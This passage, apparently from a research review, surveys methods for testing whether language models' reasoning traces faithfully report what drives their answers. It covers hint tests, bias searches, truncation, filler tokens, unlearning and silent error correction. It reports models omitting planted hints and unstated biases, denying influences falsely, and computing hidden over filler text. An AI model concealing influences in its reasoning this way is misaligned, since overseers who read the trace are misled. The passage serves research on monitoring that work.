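Young concludes that models are least likely to mention social pressure and most likely to mention rule-breaking, perhaps because safety training encourages them to flag ethical violations. The Sonnet column fits this well, but the last column puts sycophancy at the top, so the pattern depends partly on the judge. Young's unethical hint also instructed the model to use the stolen answer, whereas Anthropic's left the choice to the model. This difference in wording may explain some of the gap between 79.4% here and the 19% and 41% that Chen and colleagues found.

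Whether a hint agrees with the model's own working seems to matter even more. The hints in Cornish and Rogers's puzzles always pointed to (A), which was right in 146 cases and wrong in 299. The counts below cover every response, including the large majority in which R1 kept its answer.

| Hint | Mentioned when it was right | Mentioned when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A user tentatively thinks the answer is (A) | 6 of 146 (4%) | 89 of 299 (29.8%) |
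| A developer's note states that the answer is (A) | 2 of 146 (1.4%) | 283 of 299 (94.6%) |

R1 solved 444 of the 445 puzzles with no hint, so it may have worked out the answer without using the note, in which case the 1.4% does not show concealment. Cornish and Rogers reply that the model still had to choose to ignore the note, and that a faithful trace would report this choice. That reply is weak, because a factor the model ignored did not cause the answer, and a trace that leaves it out omits nothing important.

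Their better evidence is how often R1 went back over its work. Without a hint, it double-checked or looked for another arrangement in 62.3% of the puzzles whose answer was (A). With the correct developer's note, the rate fell to 45.2%, although R1 mentioned the note in only two of those traces. With the incorrect note, it rose to 99.7%. So the correct note probably changed how R1 worked through the puzzles, even though it did not change the answer. The puzzles were easy, and the result comes from one model. Cornish and Rogers also detected rechecking partly by phrases such as "double-check", and point out that the hint may have changed only the wording and not the underlying computation.

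The most likely explanation is that R1 mentions a hint when the hint contradicts its working and it has to deal with the conflict. In several of the 30 traces that acknowledge the wrong note, R1 derives the right answer, notices that the note conflicts with it, looks for a reading of the puzzle that would fit the note, then gives up and answers (A) with a caveat. This fits the suggestion in *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning*, an Alignment Forum post, that models leave out information when stating it would not benefit them.

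If models mention hints mainly when the hints conflict with their own reasoning, the usual hint test overestimates how often traces disclose influences in everyday use, because most of these tests use wrong hints. When a user's opinion happens to match the model's first guess, there is no conflict to write about. The opinion can still lead the model to check its answer less, and the trace will rarely show that it did. A reader also can't assume that a model that mentions one cue would have mentioned another.

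Nor is a model that seldom follows hints necessarily open about the ones it does follow. *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, a LessWrong post covering newer models, measured the two tendencies separately and corrected for baseline answers. Gemini 3 Flash followed cues most often but was in the middle of the range for concealing them. GPT-5.5 concealed the most and followed cues only moderately often. An evaluator therefore needs both numbers. (Asking the model afterwards whether a cue influenced it is a different test, with problems of its own.)

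### Searching for influences nobody planted

A hint test can find only the influence that a researcher thought to plant, and few real prompts contain leaked answers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automate the search for influences in ordinary application files. They tested seven models on choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans, and admitting students to university. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in a model's decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

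A language model first reads 30 sample files, three from each of ten groups of similar files, and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or how formally they write. It doesn't see any of the tested model's decisions. For each concept, it also writes instructions for adding the concept to a file, removing it, and recognising it in a trace. A model then uses these instructions to write two versions of each file, one that promotes the concept and one that removes it or plays it down. A judge model discards concepts whose paired files also differ in other ways. This step eliminated 42% of the candidates.

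The tested model now decides on both versions of each file. Pairs that get the same decision provide no evidence of influence, so the analysis uses only the flipped ones. Let b be the number of pairs where the model accepts only the version that promotes the concept, and c the number where it accepts only the other version. If the concept makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far they are from that:

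χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

With 60 flips one way and 40 the other, χ² is 4, which just passes the usual 5% threshold for a single test. Testing dozens of concepts would produce a few such results by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the 5% threshold by the number of concepts they test.

The last requirement is that most traces do not cite the concept as a reason. A judge model reads the traces from the flipped pairs, and the search drops any concept cited in more than 30% of them. A trace that only repeats the attribute from the file does not count as citing it.

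In the loan task, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, though the financial details stayed the same. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In the pair of traces that Arcuschin and colleagues print, it never cites religion. It treats the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one trace and as a weakness outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

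This is strong evidence that an unstated influence affected the decisions as a group, but it can't show that religion decided any particular application. An effect of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means that b exceeds c by about 93. With the reported p-value of about 9 in 10 million, that implies roughly 225 flips in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 are noise, about as many of the 225 probably are too. Religion would then have caused only about a quarter of all the flips, and the printed pair could be one it didn't cause.

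The same arithmetic affects the 12.4% mention rate. A trace from a flip that religion did not cause has no influence to disclose, yet it counts as silent. In the extreme case where all the mentions came from flips that religion did cause, the mention rate among those flips would be nearly 50%, above the 30% threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since religion may also have counted against some applicants. Even at 50%, half of the traces from affected decisions would omit the cause. Still, the search would be better with the kind of chance correction that hint tests use.

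The 30% threshold also excludes a concept that 35% of the traces cite, even though the other 65% omit it. Arcuschin and colleagues say that the exact threshold matters little because most concepts come up either very often or hardly ever. More seriously, their definition counts a statement that a concept is "not a factor" as a mention, so a false denial of an influence counts as disclosure. Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentions demographic details far more than the other models, sometimes writes in loan decisions that they are irrelevant to the financial assessment. If those details did affect the decision, the denial would mislead a reader more than leaving them out would, and this search would not report it.

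To test whether the search finds hidden influences, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to favour or disfavour particular attributes without saying so. The search caught 34 of the 40 secret biases. When the instructions told the model to state its bias openly, the search correctly reported none of the 40 as hidden.

On the unmodified models, the search repeatedly found unstated preferences for female applicants and for applicants from ethnic minorities. It also found influences that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications. The effects were mostly between 2 and 6 points. A third of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the weaker ones need confirming. The search also can't find a concept that the proposing model doesn't generate, and it misses cases where a trace cites a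 stand-in for the attribute, such as a hobby that is more common in one group.

Arcuschin and colleagues found as many unstated biases in loan decisions by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in those by a closely related model without reasoning training. By contrast, Chua and Evans's hint tests had found that reasoning models were much better at reporting cues that point directly to an answer. Reasoning training may help a model report an obvious hint but do little to help it report a slight preference spread over thousands of decisions, though one pair of models on one task is not enough evidence to settle this.

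### Whether a missing hint makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test wrongly counts an incomplete trace as an unfaithful one. They are right that a missing hint does not show that the whole trace is false, since the test does not check the stated reasons.

They support their case partly by comparing the hint test with two other checks. On three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the switched cases unfaithful. They then checked whether the written reasoning in those same traces had affected the answer. One check replaces the trace with an ellipsis, and the trace passes if the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget one step at a time, and the trace passes if forgetting any single step changes the answer the model gives without a trace. On every dataset and with every hint, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces they could evaluate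 passed the forgetting check.

The ellipsis check gave much more mixed results. On one set of science questions, 47 of 65 Qwen-3-32B traces passed when the hint marked an option with black squares. For Llama-3.3-70B, 1 of 471 traces passed when the hint placed the answer in the question's metadata.

The hint test still stands, because these checks measure something else. Zaman and Srivastava themselves showed, by removing the professor hint but keeping the trace, that a trace can contain steps that matter and still omit a cause of the answer. Calling such a trace faithful because its steps mattered would be the mistake they object to, in reverse.

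Their other argument rests on a new measure, faithful@k. If a model leaves out the hint only because a trace has to compress its reasoning, they suggest, then sampling more traces should eventually produce one that mentions it. If the model is truly unfaithful, more samples should make no difference. For each question they sampled 128 traces and kept the n whose answer switched to the hinted one. If m of those mention the hint, then

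faithful@k = the average over questions of 1 − (n − m choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the probability that none of the k traces drawn from the n mentions the hint, so the whole expression is the probability that at least one does.

The results depended heavily on the type of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@16 was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. With hints in the metadata or black squares, taking more samples had little effect for most models, but Qwen-3-32B's score rose steadily with all three kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

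Faithful@k has to rise with k whenever the model mentions the hint at all. Suppose a model mentions it in 5% of its traces, at random. The chance that at least one of 16 traces does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. That score makes the model look as if it usually discloses the hint, but a reader sees only one trace, which leaves the hint out 95% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the charge of cherry-picking and give two replies based on the shape of the curves. The first is that random mentions would not produce a steady rise, but the 5% example shows that they can. The second is that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the professor curve climbs and the others stay nearly flat. But random mentions would produce similar growth only if the starting rates were similar, and they are far apart. In the single-trace results for Gemma on school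 science questions, the judge found a mention in 246 of 1,427 professor cases (17%) and in 10 of 2,282 metadata cases (0.4%). Random mentions at those rates would give about 95% and 7% at k = 16, so chance alone can produce one steep curve and one flat one.

Their judge's errors can also inflate faithful@k. In the check against human labels, the judge wrongly marked about 11% of the traces that did not acknowledge the hint as acknowledging it. Zaman and Srivastava consider this harmless. It mostly is for the comparison with other tests, because they used only traces that the judge had marked as not acknowledging the hint, but faithful@k needs only one positive verdict in k. If such errors were independent, a question whose traces never acknowledged the hint would still score almost 85% at k = 16. The errors probably cluster on certain questions, and the flat curves suggest that they are much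 rarer for metadata and black squares, so the real inflation is smaller, but measuring it would require a better judge.

Faithful@1 is therefore the relevant figure for anyone who has to rely on a single trace. Higher values of k are useful to an auditor who can rerun the model. If only one of 16 traces mentions a professor's opinion that was in the prompt, the auditor can remove the opinion and rerun the model to test whether it influenced the answer.

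## Testing for stated steps that did no work

Researchers test the reasons a trace states, which hint tests do not check, by altering the trace or the model's knowledge of what the trace states and seeing whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer (a null result) means something different in each of the five main methods.

| Intervention | What the evaluator changes | What the evaluator measures | What a null result means |
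|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the trace after a given sentence | Whether the answer matches the one after the full trace | The model did not need the text after the cut |
| Inserted mistake | Replaces one step with a wrong version | Whether the answer changes | The model ignored the step, or got the right content from somewhere else |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the trace and keeps its content | Accuracy | The exact wording carried no hidden information |
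| Filler | Replaces the trace with dots or other empty text | Accuracy against no trace at all, or whether the answer changes | No gain in accuracy: extra space alone does not help. No change in the answer: the model did not need the words |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the content of one step | Whether the answer it gives without a trace changes | The model did not use that content, had another route, or did not really forget |

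### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried all of these tests except unlearning on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The model's traces averaged four sentences, so the results are out of date, but evaluators still use the test designs.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what was left. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. How much the answers depended on the trace did not track how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra.

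If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning trace is cut short, it could reach that answer without writing out the remaining steps. Those steps may still have contributed to the answer in the full trace, because a model that has to answer early may do the same work internally.

Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. One question gave the share of people who own a television as 30%, and the share of those who own at least four as 24%. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The right answer was 7.2%, so this step clearly affected the answer. When the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, but it may also have corrected the error. It is also possible that the rewritten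 sentence did not contain a plausible mistake, since the rewriting produced one only about 80% of the time.

Larger models also depended less on the trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could already answer without the trace. If so, steps that don't affect the answer should be most common on questions that are easy for the model, and many questions are easy for current models.

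In the paraphrase test, a model that had not seen the question reworded the opening of the trace, and the original model continued from the reworded version. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the original model was not storing information in its choice of words where a reader would miss it. The test does not show whether the stated steps affected the answer, because a model that ignored its trace completely would also keep its accuracy.

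### Replacing the trace with filler

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with strings of dots to test whether the extra computation alone improved accuracy. Accuracy was no better than with no trace, and it dropped slightly on some tasks.

That result no longer holds for large models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. To check whether the model was computing at the dots, they copied its stored internal state at those positions from one question's run into another's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that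 answer in 13% of cases.

This changes how to read the filler test. If an evaluator replaces a long trace with equally long filler, such as dots, and the answer stays the same, the model may have done over the dots the computation it had previously done in words. An unchanged answer is therefore no longer enough to conclude that the model didn't use the original trace, as it reasonably was in 2023. Brauer and colleagues found that the model also computes differently in the two cases. When it writes a trace, each intermediate value appears inside the model just before the model writes it down, whereas with dots the values are spread across the positions, in a layout closer to the one for answering in a single pass. The ellipsis check that Zaman and Srivastava used is less vulnerable to hidden computation, because three dots leave little room for it.

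Filler can also make a trace look necessary when it was not, because some filler lowers accuracy by itself. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B scored about 90% on a multiplication task. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy slightly, while the names of animals, fruits or colours cut it to nearly zero. An evaluator who had replaced a trace with a list of animals would have seen accuracy collapse and might have wrongly concluded that the model had relied on the trace. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points, but more than 64 padding tokens badly hurt the performance of three of the four models.

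### Unlearning a step

Editing the text leaves the model's own knowledge in place. If a trace states that copper conducts electricity and an evaluator deletes the sentence, the model still knows that copper conducts electricity. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, go after the knowledge instead:

1. Have the model answer a question directly, and again after writing a trace. Keep the cases where the two answers agree.
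2. Take one sentence of the trace and train the model briefly to make its content words less likely. Change only the layers thought to store facts, and hold the model's output on other sentences steady.
3. Ask the question again, without a trace.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with the next sentence.

A trace passes the unlearning test if making the model forget a single sentence from it changes the answer. Tutek and colleagues ran this test on four small open models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, and between 22% and 71% of traces passed. They also inserted mistakes into the same traces, which changed the answer in 16% to 65% of cases. Unlearning changed the answer more often than inserted mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

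They give three possible explanations for a null result. The training may have failed to remove the knowledge, since it lowered the probability of the target sentence by only 19% to 72% on average. The model may have had several valid routes to the answer, so losing one made no difference. Or the trace may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat the pass rate as a lower bound on how often traces are faithful.

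It is not a strict lower bound, because forgetting does some collateral damage. In the worst case, Mistral-7B on questions about sports, unlearning one sentence changed 5.2% of the answers to other questions from the same set. A trace has about five sentences. If such accidents were independent, 1 − 0.948⁵, or about 23%, of traces would pass without the forgotten sentence having mattered. The pass rate there was 45%, so most of the effect probably survives. (The true accident rate is also likely to be lower, since some of those other questions depended on the same facts.)

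The model gives the same answer with and without the traces in this test, so every trace would fail a truncation test at the first cut. Yet inserting a mistake into the traces often changed the answer, so the model did read them even though it did not need them. Where unlearning a sentence changed the answer, the sentence described knowledge that the model uses even when it writes nothing down. Text that added nothing to the answer can therefore still be a fair description of what the answer is based on. Lanham and colleagues had made the same point in general terms when they wrote that reasoning produced after the conclusion is not necessarily unfaithful.

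Readers are poor at identifying which steps affect a model's answer. Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate how strongly individual steps supported the answer. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much unlearning each step changed the answer's probability.

### When the model commits to its answer

Li and colleagues estimated when each model settled on its answer by applying the "logit lens" to its internal state at the end of each step. This method feeds an intermediate state directly into the model's output layer to see what word the model would produce. If the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as committed. They also checked whether the text so far had stated that answer. Across nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

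They sorted the mismatches, 168,302 in all, into five types.

| Type | What the detector looks for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | Signal and text disagree, and the signal hardly moves | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The signal jumps between two steps, with no matching change in the text | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | Signal and text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | Signal and text disagree for a while, then agree again without any revision in the text | 5.2% |
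| Premature convergence | The signal reaches the answer at least two steps before the text does | 1.4% |

In a typical confabulated case, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 had to identify which of five runners had the highest average speed. The signal for the right runner was 0.97 after the first step. The model then calculated the speeds in ten more steps, all correct, and named that runner.

The commitment measure has weaknesses, some of which Li and colleagues point out. It tracks when the model is ready to write the answer, which is not quite the same as when it has solved the problem. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B used a standard inequality to show that an expression is at least 16, but the measure stayed at 0.00. It rose to 1.00 only on the next line, where the model wrote that the minimum is 16. Because the measure tracks the correct answer, it also makes a model that settled early on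 a wrong one look undecided.

The 58.0% share for confabulated steps, the largest category, may well be too high. Li and colleagues describe these steps as text written after commitment, but their detector requires only a mismatch and a change in the signal of less than 0.02. It does not require the signal to be high, so a step also counts if the text has stated the answer while the signal stays near zero, even though by this measure the model has not committed to an answer. This probably happened with Gemma 3 27B, whose design compresses its output probabilities. All 5,880 of its mismatches were classified as confabulated steps. Leaving Gemma out lowers the share only to 56.5%, and in a check of 1,704 confabulated steps the average signal was 0.85, which supports the researchers' reading of those steps. But they also report that about 85% of confabulated steps come from traces where the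 signal was not two or more steps ahead of the text. That is hard to reconcile with long stretches of writing after commitment, unless many traces never state the answer in a form that the matching rule recognises.

One step can meet the criteria for several types of failure. In an audit of 9,613 mismatched steps, 68.4% did, but Li and colleagues write that this figure overstates the overlap. The audited steps came from the most severe cases, and the researchers had to reconstruct the signal from the text because they had not saved all the internal states. In a larger pool of 12,004 traces, 73.1% set off exactly one detector.

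The best evidence that confabulated steps don't affect the answer comes from editing them. In 1,733 traces where only the confabulation detector had flagged anything, Li and colleagues replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another question's trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, compared with 2.1 points when they replaced a random other step. They also cut traces off at a confabulated step and compared this with cutting one or two steps away. Cutting at the confabulated step gave accuracy 8 points higher on logical deduction puzzles but made no difference on competition maths and graduate-level science. Late text therefore seems to be padding mainly where the answer is simple, and it may still contribute to the calculation on harder problems.

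### Idle claims in a trace that matters

A single step can have little or no effect on the answer even when the trace as a whole matters a great deal. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, replacing one correct functional-group mention with a wrong one barely changed the probability of the answer. The researchers then made larger changes to the trace and let the model write a new answer, using 4,950 cases that Chem-R, a small chemistry model, had originally answered correctly.

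| Change to the trace | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Replace functional-group names with synonyms | 2.3% |
| Corrupt every functional-group claim | 7% |
| Swap in another molecule's whole trace | About 30% |

Swapping in synonyms should change nothing, so the 2.3% drop is roughly the effect of editing the text at all. That leaves a drop of about 5 points due to the claims themselves. This also helps explain how a trace can contain invented chemistry and still reach the right answer. When Chem-R turned a description into exactly the right molecule, about 31% of its traces mentioned at least one functional group that was in neither the description nor the molecule.

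Chem-R also often drafts fragments of the molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes a structure as a line of characters. Among correct answers whose trace contained such a draft, corrupting the draft made 11.4% wrong, against 5.7% for corrupting the functional-group claims. Most of the drafts were incomplete, so the model was not simply copying a finished answer. A chemist reading the trace would naturally concentrate on the prose, even though the fragments affected the answer more often.

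The 30% also needs careful interpretation, because another molecule's trace contains fragments and names that point to the wrong structure and can pull the answer toward it. The effect was milder with the drafts, where a wrong structure did more damage than a masked one. The whole-trace swap therefore measures how much a bad trace can mislead the model, which is probably more than the original trace contributed.

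### Direct and indirect effects

Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis to measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the trace. Let x be the prompt without the hint and x_h the prompt with it. Let c be the trace that the model writes without the hint, and c_h the trace that it writes with it. Let p(prompt, trace) be the probability of the hinted answer given that pair. Then, averaging over questions:

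direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

For the direct effect, the evaluator adds the hint and keeps the trace that the model wrote without it. For the indirect effect, the evaluator leaves the hint out and pastes in the trace that the model wrote under its influence. Take an invented question with these probabilities of the hinted answer:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
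|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the hint** | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **Prompt with the hint** | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. They sum to 0.55, but the hint's total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The remaining 0.25 appears only when the hint and the altered trace are both present and reinforce each other, so the two effects are not shares of the total.

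Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces that never mention the hint. On the three small models, the indirect effect was often about as large as the direct effect when the hint was a professor's opinion. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked an option. They explain the difference by proposing that metadata gives the model the answer outright, so the trace only justifies it afterwards, while the subtler squares influence the reasoning itself.

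A trace that doesn't mention a hint often still affects the answer, but that doesn't make it a true account of the model's reasoning. A model that has read a professor's opinion that the answer is B may write an argument for B, and that argument may make it more likely to choose B, without telling the reader why it argued for B. The indirect effect also doesn't show which sentences affected the answer. If the trace ends with "so the answer is B", copying that line would be enough to produce an indirect effect, even if the rest of the trace had no effect.

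By contrast, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect on Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, in both sets of questions that Zaman and Srivastava tried. The trace written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. They suggest that the trace may play a suppressive role. The model may have argued for its own answer and then given the hinted one anyway, but the averages don't show whether it did.

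### Redundant routes and unnatural text

Redundancy is the main reason a step that matters can appear to have no effect. Suppose a model calculates 12 × 15 = 180 in its trace, then checks the result by adding 120 and 60. Changing either line alone leaves the other intact, and the model still answers 180. Changing both might well change the answer. An evaluator who tests one line at a time would wrongly conclude that the calculation did nothing.

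Li and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. Replacing a random step with unrelated text lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Yet writing a trace raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 68.6% for the five models they also tested without one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different sets of traces and the swaps used only traces where a single detector had fired. Still, a gain of about 40 points would be hard to explain if nearly every step were as dispensable as it looks on its own.

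The same content may also be available from the prompt or from the model's memory. Unlearning partly addresses memory. If the trace repeats a claim, the evaluator can edit every mention together, as the chemistry researchers did in their flip test. Redundancy with the prompt can't fully explain their result, because even the functional groups that the model had worked out for itself hardly affected the answer. None of these methods can test every combination of steps, since even a ten-step trace has 1,023 combinations.

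Unnatural text causes the opposite error, making unused steps look important. A model rarely sees its own reasoning cut off partway or containing a mistake someone else inserted, so it may react to the unusual text itself. Tutek and colleagues add that an inserted mistake can lead a model to follow the faulty text instead of what it knows, so a changed answer does not prove that the model was using the original step. The synonym swap in the chemistry study is a good control for this, and so is making the same edit at a neighbouring step. Taking replacement text from the model's other traces also helps, because the model could have written it.

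### Idle steps and false reasons

An evaluator can edit a sentence in the trace to test whether that sentence affected the answer. But the model may have taken the fact in that sentence directly from the prompt, so to test whether the fact affected the answer, the evaluator has to change it in the prompt and run the model again from the start.

In the invented school roof case, the guarantee influenced the model's choice of firm B, but the distance to the firm's office did not. Editing a sentence about either factor could still change the choice or leave it unchanged.

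| Sentence in the trace | Choice after editing the sentence | Choice after changing the fact in the file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Firm B has the longer guarantee" | Firm A | Firm A | Working step, true reason |
| "Firm B has the longer guarantee" | Firm B | Firm A | Idle step, true reason |
| "Firm B's office is nearer" | Firm A | Firm B | Working step, false reason |
| "Firm B's office is nearer" | Firm B | Firm B | Idle step, false reason |

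The mediation results suggest how a step could affect the answer while giving a false reason for it. The head teacher's wish leads the model to argue for firm B, and the argument it happens to write is about the office. If a tester corrupts that argument halfway through, the model may switch to firm A. But if the tester instead changes the office's location in the file, the model writes a different argument for firm B.

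In the chemistry study, some stated steps had little effect on the answer even though they gave a true reason for it. In 669 cases where the researchers could compare the two edits, corrupting functional groups in the trace made 5.1% of correct answers wrong, while corrupting them in the input made 41.3% wrong. Functional groups therefore did affect the answer, and traces that repeated them correctly gave a real cause, but the model was reading them from the question rather than from the trace. Using trace edits alone would make these traces look much worse than they are.

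Barez and colleagues would call such a sentence causally irrelevant, since one could reverse it and get the same answer. They would be right about the sentence, but the fact it states did affect the answer. A written step that has no effect but gives a true reason still misrepresents how the model used its written work, and a reader who checks that step has not checked what the answer came from. The reader would still be correct to expect a different guarantee, or a different functional group, to change the answer. If the step had no effect and the reason were false, that expectation would also be wrong.

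## Silent error correction and other mixed cases

A trace can contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with the same triangle, whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. A model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse, the longest side, as 16 cm. Later, without ever saying that 16 was wrong, it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the correct perimeter of 30 cm. If it had used 16, it would have answered 33 cm.

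The change from 16 to 13 looks like an omission, because the trace does not show what caused it. The model may have worked out the root again, or remembered that 5, 12 and 13 make a right triangle. It also looks like a misrepresentation, because the trace gives 16 as the length of the hypotenuse and the answer did not use that length. Both can be true. But the model may also have had 13 all along and written 16 by mistake, since models usually pick each word with some randomness and occasionally pick an unlikely one. In that case the trace left out no correction, and its only fault is a wrong number that a reader might take for a real step.

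An evaluator can separate these possibilities fairly well. Suppose the line before the 16 correctly gives the sum of the squares as 169.

- Regenerate the line with the 16 many times. If the model nearly always writes 13 there, the 16 was probably a slip.
- Replace the 16 with 17, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If it still goes on to use 13, the stated hypotenuse had no effect on the answer.
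- Change the 169 to 196, whose root is 14, and again let the model continue. If it now uses 14, it took the value from the line above. If it still uses 13, the value came from the question or from memory.

Deleting the later text is essential. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model works towards its answer step by step while it writes, but tends to take the answer from the text when it reads a finished chain. If the evaluator changed the 16 and left "30 cm" at the bottom, the model would probably copy the 30.

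In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal states to tell correct traces from wrong ones. Given one of each, it ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time, although the models rated their confidence in wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as in correct ones. So a model's internal state can register an error that its trace doesn't mention. But the researchers tried four ways of using this signal to repair the errors, and none worked. Finding such a signal next to the 16 would therefore not show that the model used it to get to 13.

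### Errors that researchers inserted

Inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning can reveal idle steps, but it also shows how models reach a right answer after a wrong number. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, studied this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all now long out of date. They had each model solve school-level word problems and kept only the solutions with valid reasoning and a correct answer. Then they changed one number in each solution, usually by no more than 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted the model as having recovered if its final answer was still right. Three annotators sorted the recoveries by hand.

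| What the model writes after the error | Label |
|---|---|
| A comment that points out the error | Faithful |
| The calculation again, without comment | Faithful |
| The right value straight away, without comment | Faithful |
| Incoherent text, then the right answer | Unfaithful |
| The right value, with no sign of where it came from | Unfaithful |

The paper's main text describes a faithful recovery as one where the model explicitly identifies its error, but in two of the three kinds labeled faithful, the trace never mentions the mistake, so these are silent corrections too. The rates of faithful recovery are therefore an upper limit on how often the models explicitly identified their errors. The triangle trace might even count as faithful if the 13 came directly after the 16.

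In the first experiment, Yee and colleagues made the wrong number either 1 or 101 too high, expecting the models to notice large errors more easily. All three models recovered more often from the large errors, but in different ways. GSM8K was the hardest of the four problem sets by most recovery rates. These are the GSM8K results as shares of all responses.

| Model | Faithful, small error | Faithful, large error | Unfaithful, small error | Unfaithful, large error |
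|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.7% | 81.1% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.7% | 1.8% | 65.0% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6% | 7.0% | 29.2% | 72.3% |

The second experiment gave the models reason to expect errors. Replacing ten characters in the earlier text with random ones made GPT-4's recoveries faithful more often, but Claude 3 Opus's recoveries became almost entirely unfaithful. A prompt to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" had a smaller effect on how often the models recovered, but it raised the rate of faithful recovery for all three models. For Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K, that rate rose from 3% to 16%.

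The third experiment tested only GPT-4 and varied how much evidence the text contained for the right value. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of errors in numbers that the text had already given correctly, 79% of errors in newly calculated numbers, and 26% of errors where the wrong number appeared twice.

One trace from this last group closely resembles the triangle example. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in both places it appeared. GPT-4 used the $123 to give Daisy $173, but then added $100, $125 and $173 to get $398. It silently restored Samantha's amount and kept the error in Daisy's. The correct total is $400, so the study counts this as no recovery. A count based on right answers therefore misses some silent corrections.

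### One mechanism or two

Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries come from separate mechanisms. They use a standard argument from neuropsychology that if the same change pushes two behaviours in different directions, a single process probably doesn't produce both.

Much of the data has a simpler explanation, though. A model might have a single mechanism that detects errors with varying strength, so that it corrects an error silently when the signal is weak and comments on it or redoes the sum when the signal is strong. GPT-4's results fit this explanation well. Its recoveries shifted from unfaithful to faithful when the errors were larger. Repeated errors, which look more like correct values, had the opposite effect on SVAMP, another of the problem sets. The faithful rate fell from 55% to 14%, and the unfaithful rate rose from 21% to 41%.

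Claude 3 Opus is harder to explain this way. Across all four problem sets, random characters raised its total recovery rate from about 68% to 99%, while its faithful recoveries fell from 30 to 7, out of about 975 responses in each condition. If the noise had only made the model more likely to detect errors, faithful recoveries should have risen too. These counts are small, but they fell on every problem set.

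The numbers don't generalize well to other models. The same treatment had opposite effects on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and Llama 3 fitted neither pattern, since large errors raised both of its rates. The finding most likely to last is that making a model better at recovering from errors doesn't necessarily make it better at disclosing them.

### Newer tests on reasoning models

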